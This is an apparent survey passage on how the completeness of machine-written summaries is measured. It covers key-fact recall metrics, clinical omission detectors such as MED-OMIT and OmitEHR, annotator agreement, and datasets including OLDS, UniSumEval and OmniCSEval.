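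Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use the same weighted formula to evaluate long answers to questions, and derive the weights from a language model's ratings. The model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, and again for how central it is to the topic. Jafari and colleagues rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add the two in chosen proportions. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales gets a weight of zero, so leaving it out does not lower the answer's score.

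*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) uses a coarser scheme, in which a language model lists facts, or "nuggets", and labels each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is welcome but not necessary. The scheme dates from a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems, in which human assessors listed and labelled the facts. If the alarms were the only vital fact in the pump report, a score that counted only vital facts would be 0 for Summary A and 1 for B and C.

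In some fields, experts can write the list before anyone has seen the document. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses a 26-item checklist, developed with legal researchers, for summaries of court cases. An item passes if the machine's summary and the reference both contain the information, or if neither does. *Gavel* (2026) uses the same 26 items, which include the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. It also compares the facts in the two summaries that the checklist doesn't cover, because no checklist can anticipate everything in a case. Checklists suit documents that resemble one another. A checklist for reports on equipment trials would surely include safety failures, but its writer might not anticipate an odd result that makes a particular report worth reading.

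### Drawing the list from the source

A hospital that asks a model for a summary has no reference summary to compare it with, because it would not need the model if someone had already written a good one. Several methods therefore use the source to list what the summary should include.

QuestEval does it with questions. The program takes each name and noun in the source as an answer and generates a question to go with it. It discards any question that its own question-answering model gets wrong when it has the source to hand. The model then tries to answer the remaining questions from the summary alone, and estimates how likely it is that the summary contains an answer to each. Recall is a weighted average of these estimates:

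recall = Σ W(q) × P(the summary answers q) ÷ Σ W(q)

Here q is a question and W(q) is its weight, the chance that a human summary would answer it. Because a source yields many trivial questions, Scialom and colleagues trained another model to estimate this weight. They trained it on news articles with editors' summaries, so the method needs reference summaries for training but not for the document whose summary is being scored. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which presents a system for summarizing documents in languages with few digital resources, explains that a summary loses points if it can't answer a heavily weighted question.

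The recall score correlated at 0.38 with the experts' relevance ratings, about twice as high as single-word ROUGE with one reference. The learned weights added little, raising the correlation of the full metric, which also includes precision, from 0.375 to 0.392. These weights reflect newspaper editors' habits, so they might be even less useful for a pump report.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding what an answer has left out of a set of source texts. One breaks the answer and the texts into single statements, drops the irrelevant ones, and asks a language model which statements imply which others. A source statement is covered if something in the answer implies it, directly or through a chain of other statements. This produces an exact list of what is missing, but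 the number of comparisons grows quickly:

comparisons = 2 × answer statements × source statements + source statements × (source statements − 1)

This requires 210 comparisons for the six claims of Summary A and the ten key facts, and 47,800 for 20 claims and 200 source statements.

Another method turns the texts into questions and compares only answers to the same question, which requires far fewer comparisons. The simplest method is to give a language model the user's request, the source texts and the answer being scored in one prompt, and ask it to list what the answer covers and what it lacks. Dejl and colleagues found this surprisingly effective compared with the more elaborate methods, although it was less robust and its results were less detailed. It also relies entirely on the model's ability to detect missing content.

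OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses clinicians' past summaries to choose which sentences in a record to check for omission. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the clinician's summary of that stay reflected it. A smaller model learned from these labels to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would cover. For a new machine-written summary, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences it rates most likely to be covered by a clinician, and a larger model checks whether the summary covers them. The system shows the uncovered sentences to the clinician as possible omissions.

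The expensive model therefore makes a fixed number of checks however long the record is. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of what it cost to have a language model judge every sentence. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, two clinicians assessed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. By that count, more than four in ten flags were false alarms, which may be tolerable for a tool that prompts a second look. The review did not measure how many omissions the system failed to flag.

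The training labels are also less reliable than their number suggests. Two clinicians labelled 300 of the sentences and agreed with each other at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5-mini's agreement with them was only 0.45 and 0.41.

### Facts that never reach the list

A summary loses no points for omitting an important fact that is not on the list. Suppose FineSurE takes its key facts from a reference that omits the alarms, leaving nine facts. Summary A conveys six of them and scores 0.67, while Summary C conveys five and scores 0.56. C's conciseness also falls to 5/6, because its sentence about the alarms now matches no key fact and so counts as padding. The misleading Summary A would then rank above the useful Summary C.

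Using several references reduces this risk, since only one writer has to mention the alarms for them to be on the list. Single-reference methods lose this advantage of the Pyramid method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the original method was designed for several references, and describe collecting better references as a separate line of work. Building the list from the source avoids the problem of a careless reference writer, but a model then has to pick out the important facts.

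A list of key facts can also be incomplete because FineSurE caps automatic lists at 16 facts. That cap suits the news summaries on which Song and colleagues tested it, but a full-page summary of a long safety report could easily need more.

### Partial matches and facts split too finely

The judge's "Yes" or "No" is awkward when a summary conveys most of a fact. Xie and colleagues give an example with three claims from a clinician's note: the patient's lungs are clear, with none of three abnormal sounds; a heart murmur of a certain grade is unchanged; and the abdomen shows no masses or tenderness. One machine-written note includes the full lung finding but omits "unchanged" from the murmur and "no masses" from the abdomen. Mistral, an open model, judged that the note supported all three claims, for a score of 100%. GPT-4 and the medical experts accepted only the claim about the lungs, for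 a score of 33%.

Mistral's mistake matters because an unchanged murmur is less worrying than one that might have changed. A lenient judge overlooks missing qualifiers even when their absence makes a true sentence misleading. But a strict judge gives a note that mentions the murmur the same score as one that never mentions the heart.

OmitEHR's judge rates source sentences on a three-level scale. The middle level is for a sentence that relates to something in the summary but adds a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. The system flags only sentences at the lowest level, so if the summary mentioned a drug but not its dose, OmitEHR would probably not flag the missing dose.

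QuestEval has a related weakness, because its recall score measures whether the summary seems to answer a question, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this so that "ACL" would get the same credit as "Association for Computational Linguistics". As a result, a summary saying that one pump alarm failed would get credit for answering how many failed, even if more than one did. The precision half of the metric may catch the error.

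Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking for a verdict on the summary. They change a single fact in the source and measure whether the summary becomes less likely. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given what comes before it. If ℓ is the average logarithm of those probabilities over the summary, the measure is:

Δ = ℓ(summary, given the source) − ℓ(summary, given the altered source)

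Suppose the altered pump report says four alarms failed. Summary C says two did, so its probability should fall and Δ should be large. Summary A doesn't mention alarms, so its probability should hardly change.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included one chosen fact. Most of the facts were reasons, qualifications or quantities, which a partial match can easily miss. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the measure would identify the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that only compared texts reached 64%.

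Much of that advantage came from wording, though. Rephrasing the fact in the source without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%. Someone must also choose the fact to test, because the method can't identify which facts a summary should include.

Splitting facts too finely causes a different error. FineSurE's instructions include nine sample key facts about Kevin Carr, who ran around the world. Three of them concern the start of the journey: that he set off from Haytor, from Dartmoor, and in July 2013. A summary that omitted the start would lose a third of its score, while one that omitted that the run was unsupported and went around the world would lose a ninth. Each fact has a nominal weight of 1, but the split unintentionally gives the start of the journey a weight of 3.

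Liu and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to define an atomic fact in practice. They argue that the same list applies to every summary, so any oddities in it should not favour one system over another. This is reasonable for comparing many systems over many documents, but less reassuring for someone who takes a completeness of 60% to mean that a summary has 60% of what matters.

Merging similar facts helps a little. Jafari and colleagues group near-duplicates and keep one fact from each group. Dejl and colleagues merge statements that imply each other. The Haytor and Dartmoor facts would stay separate under their method, because Haytor is on Dartmoor, so the first fact implies the second but not the reverse. For a summary that mentions neither place, however, their method can also produce the shortest list of statements that would fill all the gaps. That list would include the Haytor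 fact and leave out the Dartmoor fact, which readers can infer from it.

### Longer summaries score higher

Adding a sentence can raise completeness but never lower it, and the effect shows up among real systems. The reference summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail part of RoSE average 55 words, and all 12 systems wrote more than that. GSum averaged 78 words and conveyed 44.5% of the content units, while SimCLS averaged 63 words and conveyed 40.5%. Liu and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score, which multiplies the share of content units by a penalty if the summary is longer than the reference:

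penalty = exp((1 − summary length ÷ reference length) ÷ α)

They choose the constant α so that the adjusted score no longer rises with length. SimCLS then scores 36.0 and GSum 34.9, so the order reverses. Neither order is simply right, because a reader with time for 78 words might well prefer the extra facts.

Longer answers don't guarantee better coverage. Jafari and colleagues compared six models on 200 requests for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list and had the highest recall (44.4%) but the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o mini made about five claims per fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and the highest precision (38.6%). Much of the Gemini model's recall came from making more claims, while GPT-4o mini's claims were better chosen.

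*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) lets the user set a target for recall, the share of important content to keep, instead of fixing the summary's length. The method builds summaries by removing sentences from the source, and it removes fewer when the target is higher.

FineSurE's conciseness score penalizes padding but not length, so a long summary made up entirely of key facts can get a perfect score. Early summarization contests set a maximum length, so every system had to choose what to leave out. Where there is no common limit, Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality. Readers could then see that Summary B, which scored higher than Summary C, was also four sentences longer.

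## Who decides what was important enough to include?

Giving the failed alarms extra weight is a judgement, though few people would dispute it. The need for such judgements is the most serious objection to scoring omissions. Two careful checkers will usually agree on whether a source supports a claim, but they may well disagree on whether a fact belonged in the summary. If annotators differ widely, a completeness score of 60% may mostly reflect a difference in taste between the summarizer and the annotator.

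### How far people agree

Evidence that people disagree about what belongs in a summary goes back decades. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes a 1961 experiment by Rath and colleagues, in which six people each picked 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20. The judges matched their own earlier choices only 55% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from inconsistent choices rather than stable differences in taste.

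Mitra, Singhal and Buckley, in *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction*, collected two human extracts for each of 50 encyclopedia articles. Each person marked the most important fifth of the paragraphs, with a minimum of five, and the two extracts were "surprisingly dissimilar". Some paragraphs clearly belonged in any extract, but the importance of many others was a matter of opinion.

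Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, argued that the usual summarization task is underconstrained, because the summarizer gets a document but no indication of what the reader wants. They asked people to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. In one version of the task, people covered whatever they thought most important, and in the other they had to answer three questions that other workers had written about the article. The table shows how many sentences per article received a given number of votes out of five.

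| Votes for a sentence | Sentences per article, free choice | Sentences per article, three questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.028 | 0.251 |
| Four or more | 0.213 | 0.712 |
| Three or more | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| Two or more | 1.695 | 2.404 |
| One or more | 5.413 | 4.524 |

The articles averaged about 17 sentences. When five people chose sentences freely, an average of 5.4 per article were picked by at least one person, but fewer than one was picked by a majority. All five agreed on only about three sentences across the 100 articles.

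Counting sentences exaggerates the disagreement, because two people can pick different sentences that state the same fact. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, had annotators mark which clauses of a document a given summary mentions. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.84 once clauses with the same information counted as interchangeable. These figures don't measure agreement on what a summary should contain, since the annotators only marked what it did contain.

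The amount of disagreement depends on the kind of document. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had 18 experts rate questions, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for clinical trials, 0.26 for the related-work sections of papers on language technology, and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Meetings and trials probably have more settled conventions about what a summary should contain. The objection is therefore weaker for a trial report than for an astrophysicist's discussion of results.

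### Counting the writers who include a fact

One answer is to weight each fact by the number of writers who mention it, as in the Pyramid method. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) states the assumption behind such counts: one writer may miss something important by chance or bias, but the others will not systematically repeat the mistake.

Zeldes and colleagues applied this idea to 32 documents, from news stories to courtroom transcripts, with five summaries of each. Most clauses appeared in none of the summaries. Of the rest, the largest group appeared in only one. In earlier work on entities, by contrast, the largest group after the unmentioned ones appeared in all five summaries. Writers seem to agree more on who and what a document is about than on what to say about them.

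Collecting summaries from more writers doesn't establish which content is important enough to include. Passonneau and Nenkova report that van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one 600-word text and found no consensus on the ideal content. New facts kept appearing as they examined more summaries.

Counting how many writers mention a fact works least well when the fact is decisive but rarely mentioned. Suppose only one writer in five would read as far as the technical appendix and mention the failed alarms. The chance that none of five independent writers mentions them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 20 writers it falls to about 1%, so the alarms would almost certainly reach the list, but they would still have only about a fifth of the weight of a fact that everyone mentions. A larger group gives a better estimate of how often people mention the alarms, but it doesn't correct the weight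 if most people overlook them.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A patient's love of iceberg lettuce is normally irrelevant, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection. Few people summarizing the conversation would think to include it.

### Stating the purpose

Another answer is to tell everyone what the summary is for. The three questions in the experiment by Kryściński and colleagues raised the number of sentences with majority support from 0.63 to 1.39 per article. Of the sentences that anyone picked, the share with majority support rose from 12% to 31%. A stated purpose helps, though most picked sentences still lacked a majority.

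Some of the improvement comes from letting whoever wrote the questions decide what was important. One of the articles reported that the glowing letters from the old Yankee Stadium had failed to sell at auction. The three questions were when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when the stadium had installed them. Both of the published summaries written to answer these questions also mentioned the failed sale, because the writers understood what the story was about. But a scorer that checked only for the three answers would have given full marks to a summary that left it out.

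A broader purpose avoids this problem but leaves more to the evaluators' judgement. "Help the head of nursing decide whether to use the software on every ward" covers the failed alarms even if nobody thought to ask about them. Evaluators would agree more if they were given the questions "How long did the trial last, and did dosing errors fall?", but those questions don't cover the alarms.

### Asking experts how serious an omission is

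A hospital could also ask experts to grade each missing fact. Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors grade facts as "critical", "important" or "other", based on how much leaving them out would affect the list of possible diagnoses. The doctors' grades matched exactly for 78% of 51 facts. Agreement between pairs of doctors, corrected for chance, was 0.62 to 0.68.

Those figures rise to between 0.71 and 0.74 if a one-grade disagreement counts as less serious than a two-grade one, so when the doctors disagreed, it was usually by only one grade. For example, one patient who had been hurt by a bowling ball was avoiding the stairs, which two doctors graded as critical and the third as important.

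Other studies suggest that people agree more about the most important content than about the rest. According to Passonneau and Nenkova, Jing and colleagues found good agreement when people produced very short summaries, and less when the same people produced longer ones. In *Behavioral Analysis*, all three physicians gave the top rating to a trial's main intervention and to its significant statistical results. The five astrophysicists rated the importance of a study's broader context at 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4 out of 5. These are selected examples, however, and the news experiment is a reason for caution because its five readers hardly ever agreed unanimously on even one sentence.

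Most of this evidence concerns central facts, which a summarizer is unlikely to leave out. People may overlook a buried warning while summarizing, yet agree that it is grave once somebody points it out. Grading severity therefore has an advantage over counting how many writers included a fact, because graders don't have to notice the fact themselves, though someone must still show it to them.

Experts can also grade a whole summary, but the result is less informative. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), evaluators deducted points for missing concepts and, separately, for missing references. Summaries by experts averaged 8.86 for completeness and those by Anthropic's Sonnet model averaged 8.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the evaluators penalized the same omissions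 or whether any of the omissions were dangerous.

### Measuring the effect on a decision

The most ambitious answer is to judge a fact's importance by the consequences of omitting it. Schumacher and colleagues' MED-OMIT metric attempts this for summaries of what a patient tells a doctor. The doctor uses such a summary to list possible diagnoses, so a fact matters if omitting it would change the list.

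GPT-4 extracts the facts from the conversation and identifies those that the summary omits, counting a fact as omitted even if only part of it is missing. It also produces up to ten possible diagnoses from the conversation, then sorts the facts by how much the diagnoses depend on them. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

In one example, a woman with heart failure complains of tiredness and dizziness. Her summary omits five facts and loses 1.8 points in total. It loses 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, which could explain the tiredness, and 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function. It loses 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble. The trip could matter more in another case, since a doctor who suspected Lyme disease would want to know about it.

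A second weight protects rare evidence. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, and then groups them again by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of n facts gets a weight of 1/n. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each gets 1/2, because a doctor who learns of one can still suspect inflammation. If eating lettuce is the only evidence for *Listeria*, it gets the full weight of 1, however unlikely the infection is. Each omitted fact then costs whichever weight is highest:

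MED-OMIT score = Σ max(importance weight, 1/n for each group containing the fact)

The score is a sum over the omitted facts, and lower is better. Suppose the failed alarms are critical to the head of nursing's decision and everything else in the pump report gets the lowest grade. Using the importance weights alone, Summary A scores 1.3, Summary B 0.1 and Summary C 0.4, so Summary A is now clearly the worst of the three.

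Adding up the penalties can hide a serious omission. Schumacher and colleagues compare two summaries to show that their weights rank them sensibly. One omits only a patient's swollen ankles, a critical fact. The other omits five lesser facts, including the patient's workload and the salty foods she has been resisting. But the penalties listed for the five facts add up to 1.7, while the penalty for omitting the swollen ankles is 1, so the total favors the summary with the critical omission. Reporting the largest single penalty alongside the total would reveal the critical omission.

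The weights also did little to separate the eight models that Schumacher and colleagues tested. The average penalty per omission was between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model, and ranking the models by weighted score gives the same order as ranking them by number of omissions. The weights may be more useful for judging a particular summary than for choosing a model.

MED-OMIT has GPT-4 rate how much each fact matters to GPT-4's own list of diagnoses. It does not repeat the diagnosis with the fact removed to see whether the decision changes. If *Listeria* is not on GPT-4's list, the lettuce gets the lowest weight.

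Doctors who checked 330 facts agreed with GPT-4's importance grades 89.3% of the time, but the form already showed them those grades, which they could leave or change. That probably raised the figure. The doctors' agreement with one another may be inflated for the same reason, if they used the same form. A stronger test would give some doctors the summary with a fact and others the summary without it, then compare their diagnoses.

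### What language models treat as important

A language model that summarizes a document also chooses what is important enough to include. *Behavioral Analysis* studied these choices by having 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. If even a model's shortest summaries answer a question, the model must treat it as important. Each model's choices were very consistent from one run to the next and broadly similar to those of the other models. The summaries consistently represented adverse effects when the trial abstracts covered them, even though only about a quarter did, so the models were not simply favouring common topics.

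What models put in their summaries correlated only weakly with what experts rated as important, at 0.24 on average and 0.35 for the best model. The experts' correlation with each other averaged only 0.37 across the four fields, which limits how well any model could do. But the models' correlation with the experts was weak even in the fields where the experts agreed more.

Models' ratings of what is important are also a poor guide to what they include in summaries. The correlation between models' stated ratings and their own summaries averaged 0.33. On a five-point scale, the physicians rated significant statistical results at 5 and the models rated them at 4, but the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

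Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, found a closer match using newer models and a different human standard. They work for Glasp, a company with a tool for highlighting web pages. They took 120 documents, each highlighted by at least 12 people, asked models to rank the sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth. They compared each popular sentence with unpopular ones of similar position and length, because readers tend to highlight early and long sentences.

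GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones. Averaged over documents, the gap was 0.196 for GPT-5.4 and 0.213 for Claude Opus 5. A single human reader, scored against the others, reached 0.182, and a word-counting method from 1958 reached 0.088. By this measure, a current model predicts what a crowd will highlight about as well as another reader would.

The two studies measure different things, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe leave the apparent conflict unresolved. Their models ranked sentences rather than writing summaries, and rewording the request changed the result by a factor of two. People also highlight what they want to keep, which may not be what they need for a decision. GPT-5.4 still dropped more than six in ten of the popular sentences.

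Models may also share habits that differ from people's. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) compared human summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models and found that the models emphasized the endings more. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted which words remained as seven models wrote shorter and shorter summaries. The models resembled one another, especially within the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, but *Behavioral Analysis* had found no consistent family resemblance. Both studies found enough similarity between models that a second model's opinion is weaker evidence than a second independent writer's.

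### When a model writes the list of key facts

A model often writes the list of important points against which another model's summary is scored, so its habits in choosing them matter for evaluation. *The Sum of All Summaries* (Ai, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) had models pick out the most important clauses of a document without seeing any summary of it, then compared the picks with everything that at least one of five human summaries had used. Of GPT-5.6-terra's picks, 74% were in a human summary, but the picks covered only 16% of what the human writers had used. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 59% and 33%.

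An evaluator relying on such a list would rarely penalize a summary for leaving out trivia, but would miss many omissions. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, since asking for the most important clauses encourages a short answer, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning to save money. Showing the models one worked example raised their coverage to 45% and 52%.

The models did much better when Ai and colleagues gave them the human summaries and asked which clauses each summary reflected. Given an example, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But this task is easier, because the human writers have already decided what matters.

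If the same model writes both the summary and the list, it may omit the same fact from both, and the score will not reflect the omission. The choice of judge can also favour related models. GPT-4 scored highest on MED-OMIT, just ahead of GPT-4o, and Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 as the judge may explain the difference.

Fact lists written by models are more reliable for comparing systems than for checking a single answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* compared GPT-4o's fact lists and scoring with versions in which human assessors edited or wrote the lists and did the scoring. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.73 to 0.90 when the researchers averaged each system's scores over all topics, but within a single topic it averaged only 0.36 to 0.54. GPT-4o also labelled 66% to 70% of its facts as vital, compared with 59% to 61% for the assessors on the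 same topics. When more facts are labelled vital, a summary loses less of its score for omitting the one that really is vital.

Having people edit the model's list is a compromise. Editing took the assessors about an hour per topic, while writing a list from scratch took two and a half hours. The automatic results agreed better with the edited lists than with the handwritten ones, possibly because the model's draft influenced the editors. Finding a missing fact is harder for an editor than removing a needless one, because it requires going back to the source.

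## What do datasets with labelled omissions show?

Researchers have built several datasets that record what summaries leave out. In the datasets that score both completeness and faithfulness, language models' summaries score far lower on completeness. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers made the labels.

### Labelling something that isn't there

An annotator who checks a claim knows what to look for. Summary B says that a neighbouring hospital already uses the pump software, so the annotator searches the pump report for that hospital. Summary A leaves out the failed alarms, and nothing in it points to them. To record that omission, the annotator must read the report, decide that the alarms matter, and confirm that the summary doesn't mention them, even in other words.

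Most teams do this work in two steps, as FineSurE does. They list the key facts, then match them to the summary's sentences. The matching is fairly easy but requires many judgements. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people check 8,133 summary sentences for factual errors and 101,013 pairs of a key fact and a summary sentence for a match.

Deciding which facts matter is slower, because it requires reading the source. Lin and colleagues could not pay clinicians to count the omissions that OmitEHR had missed, which would have meant reading about 580 sentences for each hospital admission. Even extracting facts from a finished summary takes time. Annotators for *Gavel* needed about an hour to fill in the checklist for one long summary of a court case.

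Omission labels also cause more disputes than hallucination labels. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), clinicians labelled errors in notes of medical consultations, and the researchers then settled every disagreement between those labels and a model judge's, 280 about omissions and 150 about hallucinations. These counts don't show which kind of label is disputed at a higher rate, because the clinicians labelled facts for omission and sentences for hallucination.

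Annotators need a rule for facts that a summary only partly includes. Under the guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, annotators mark a fact as not captured if the minutes refer to it only vaguely. *What's under the hood* (2024), another study of meeting summaries, distinguishes between topics that are entirely absent and topics that a summary mentions without enough detail. *What's Wrong?* (2024) had six trained graduate students label partial and total omissions in the QMSum Mistake dataset. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 on partial omissions and 0.83 on total ones, though two annotators could agree that a summary has a partial omission while thinking of different details. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024), which uses the same dataset, counts missing decisions and actions as omissions.

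### OLDS and the models of 2022

Zou and colleagues built OLDS (Omission Labels for Dialogue Summarization) when no other dataset of dialogue summaries had omission labels. It covers about 35,000 dialogues from five existing collections: chats that linguists wrote for research, everyday spoken conversations, email threads, meetings and customer-service exchanges. The summaries, about 359,000 in total, came from two sizes each of BART and T5, one size of Pegasus, and a plain Transformer with no earlier training on general text. These models are now several generations old, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

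A program made the labels by comparing each machine summary with the reference summary. It first picks out the utterances in the dialogue that overlap most with the reference. For each of these utterances, u, it then compares two sets of words:

missing words(u) = words u shares with the reference − words u shares with the machine's summary

If any words remain, the program labels the utterance as an omission. When several utterances have the same missing words, it keeps only the first.

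In one published example, Hector tells some friends that a party is off because Yuri's rabbit has died. The machine-generated summary mentions the death but not the cancellation. The program correctly labels Hector's message as containing omitted information, because the message shares the word "party" with the reference summary but not with the machine-generated one.

The reference also says that Yuri is devastated, which the summary leaves out. Hector's remark that Yuri is "really upset" supports this, but the program doesn't label it because the wording differs. Instead, it labels a message from another friend, Niamh, because it contains the word "devastated", even though she is describing how she felt when her own rabbit died.

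Three annotators spent about 120 hours in total checking the labels for 1,000 summaries. They were to reject a set of labels if it missed any critical utterance or included a needless one. They accepted 95.4% of the sets, with an agreement of 0.65. By the rejection rule, they should probably have rejected the labels for the rabbit chat. Seeing the program's labels while judging them may have made the annotators lenient.

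At least 70% of the pretrained models' summaries left something out, and almost 90% did for meetings and customer service. A single missing word counted as an omission, so these figures don't show how many of the omissions mattered. The omitted utterances were spread throughout the dialogues, so a checker could not save time by reading only the beginning or the end.

Zou and colleagues then trained detectors based on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models of the late 2010s, to find the omitted utterances without seeing the reference. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if a detector finds every omission and raises no false alarms. The best F1 was 51% for emails and 41% for meetings, where only 8% of utterances were omissions. Omissions were harder to detect in better summaries. On the research chats, the strongest design scored 56%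 on summaries by the plain Transformer and 38% on those by the larger BART, probably because BART had already included whatever was easy to spot.

In another experiment, a model revised each summary after receiving the omitted utterances separately from the rest of the dialogue. Scores were much higher than when the model received the dialogue without this separation. On chats and everyday conversations, the small T5 with this help produced summaries that scored higher than the larger BART's original ones.

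Zou and colleagues call this an upper bound. The labels came from the same reference that the summaries were scored against, so they in effect showed the model which parts of the dialogue the reference had used. When the researchers corrupted the labels, adding false omissions did more harm than withholding real ones. About half of what the best detectors flagged was wrong, so revision with a real detector would have helped less.

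### Completeness and faithfulness compared

UniSumEval, the dataset by Lee and colleagues, covers nine domains, from news and medical papers to science fiction and meetings. It has 25 sources from each domain, each summarized by nine models. GPT-4 Turbo proposed the key facts, three other models removed some, and crowdworkers then checked whether each remaining fact was correct, relevant and significant. The crowdworkers kept 2,509 of 2,673 facts but could not add any, so the list is limited to facts that GPT-4 Turbo proposed.

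On average, the summaries scored 91.1% for faithfulness and 50.4% for completeness. Lee and colleagues chose sources on which at least one model had hallucinated, which should lower faithfulness compared with ordinary documents. They did not select sources for omissions in the same way, so the gap should be wider on ordinary documents.

Longer sources lowered completeness much more than faithfulness. From short to long written documents, average completeness fell from 67.0% to 31.7%, while faithfulness rose from 92.1% to 93.1%. For dialogues, completeness fell from 56.0% to 44.8% and faithfulness from 91.0% to 88.0%. Some of the fall in completeness may be harmless. Long sources had about 14 candidate key facts and short ones about eight, so summaries that don't lengthen in proportion will score lower on completeness even if their facts are well chosen.

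Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, extended the approach with MSumBench. It has 150 sources from six domains, each in English and in a Chinese translation, and 2,250 summaries by eight models. The researchers studied human summaries to identify the kinds of information that summaries in each domain should cover, such as counterarguments and future implications for news, or decisions and proposals for meetings. GPT-4o extracted facts of these kinds, and three models voted on which to keep. Two specialists compared the resulting lists of facts with UniSumEval's and preferred the new ones 75% of the time.

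Agreement on whether a summary conveys a key fact also rose, from 0.58 in UniSumEval to 0.79 in MSumBench. This may overstate the improvement, because MSumBench's annotators saw a language model's verdict on each match before giving their own. Min, Lee and colleagues had themselves criticized a similar practice in UniSumEval's labels for factual errors. When two experts relabelled a sample of those labels, 95% of the ones they found wrong matched the AI's suggestion. MSumBench gives annotators arguments on both sides when they label factual errors, but keeps the single suggestion for key facts on the grounds that matching is simple.

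Completeness fell much more for some models than for others in Chinese. Llama 3.1 70B's score dropped from 39.2% in English to 24.8% in Chinese, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's dropped only from 54.8% to 53.6%. The documents were the same, so a model's English score is a poor guide to how much it will leave out in another language.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniCSEval, the largest of these comparisons. It tests 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including interviews, screenplays, medical consultations and meetings. Gemini 3 Pro extracted the key facts and then reviewed its own list. People checked only the facts it rejected, and restored 1,659 of them. The roughly 26,000 facts it accepted went into the dataset without human review. A DeepSeek model matched the key facts to the summaries, and agreed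 closely with human annotators on a test set of 120 summaries.

The table shows results for some of the models in the three datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSumEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 96.8% | 66.3% |
| UniSumEval | Claude 2.1 | 97.4% | 50.4% |
| MSumBench, English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% |
| MSumBench, English | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% |
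| MSumBench, English | GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| OmniCSEval | GPT-4o | 96.3% | 59.6% |
| OmniCSEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 70.4% |
| OmniCSEval | GPT-5 | 96.4% | 81.7% |

Scores from different datasets are not comparable. GPT-4o's faithfulness score is ten points higher in OmniCSEval than in MSumBench, at least partly because OmniCSEval scores single facts, while MSumBench scores whole sentences and fails a sentence if any part is wrong. Within each dataset, the most faithful model is not always the most complete. Of the nine models in UniSumEval, Claude 2.1 ranked first for faithfulness but fifth for completeness.

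Completeness also separates models much more clearly than faithfulness does. Across OmniCSEval's 28 models, faithfulness ranged from 91.0% to 96.4%, while completeness ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. On meetings, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost equally faithful (97.6% and 98.2%), but GPT-4o conveyed 36.5% of the key facts and GPT-5 conveyed 80.7%. The prompt set no length limit, so GPT-5 may have written more, but a larger share of its sentences also conveyed key facts.

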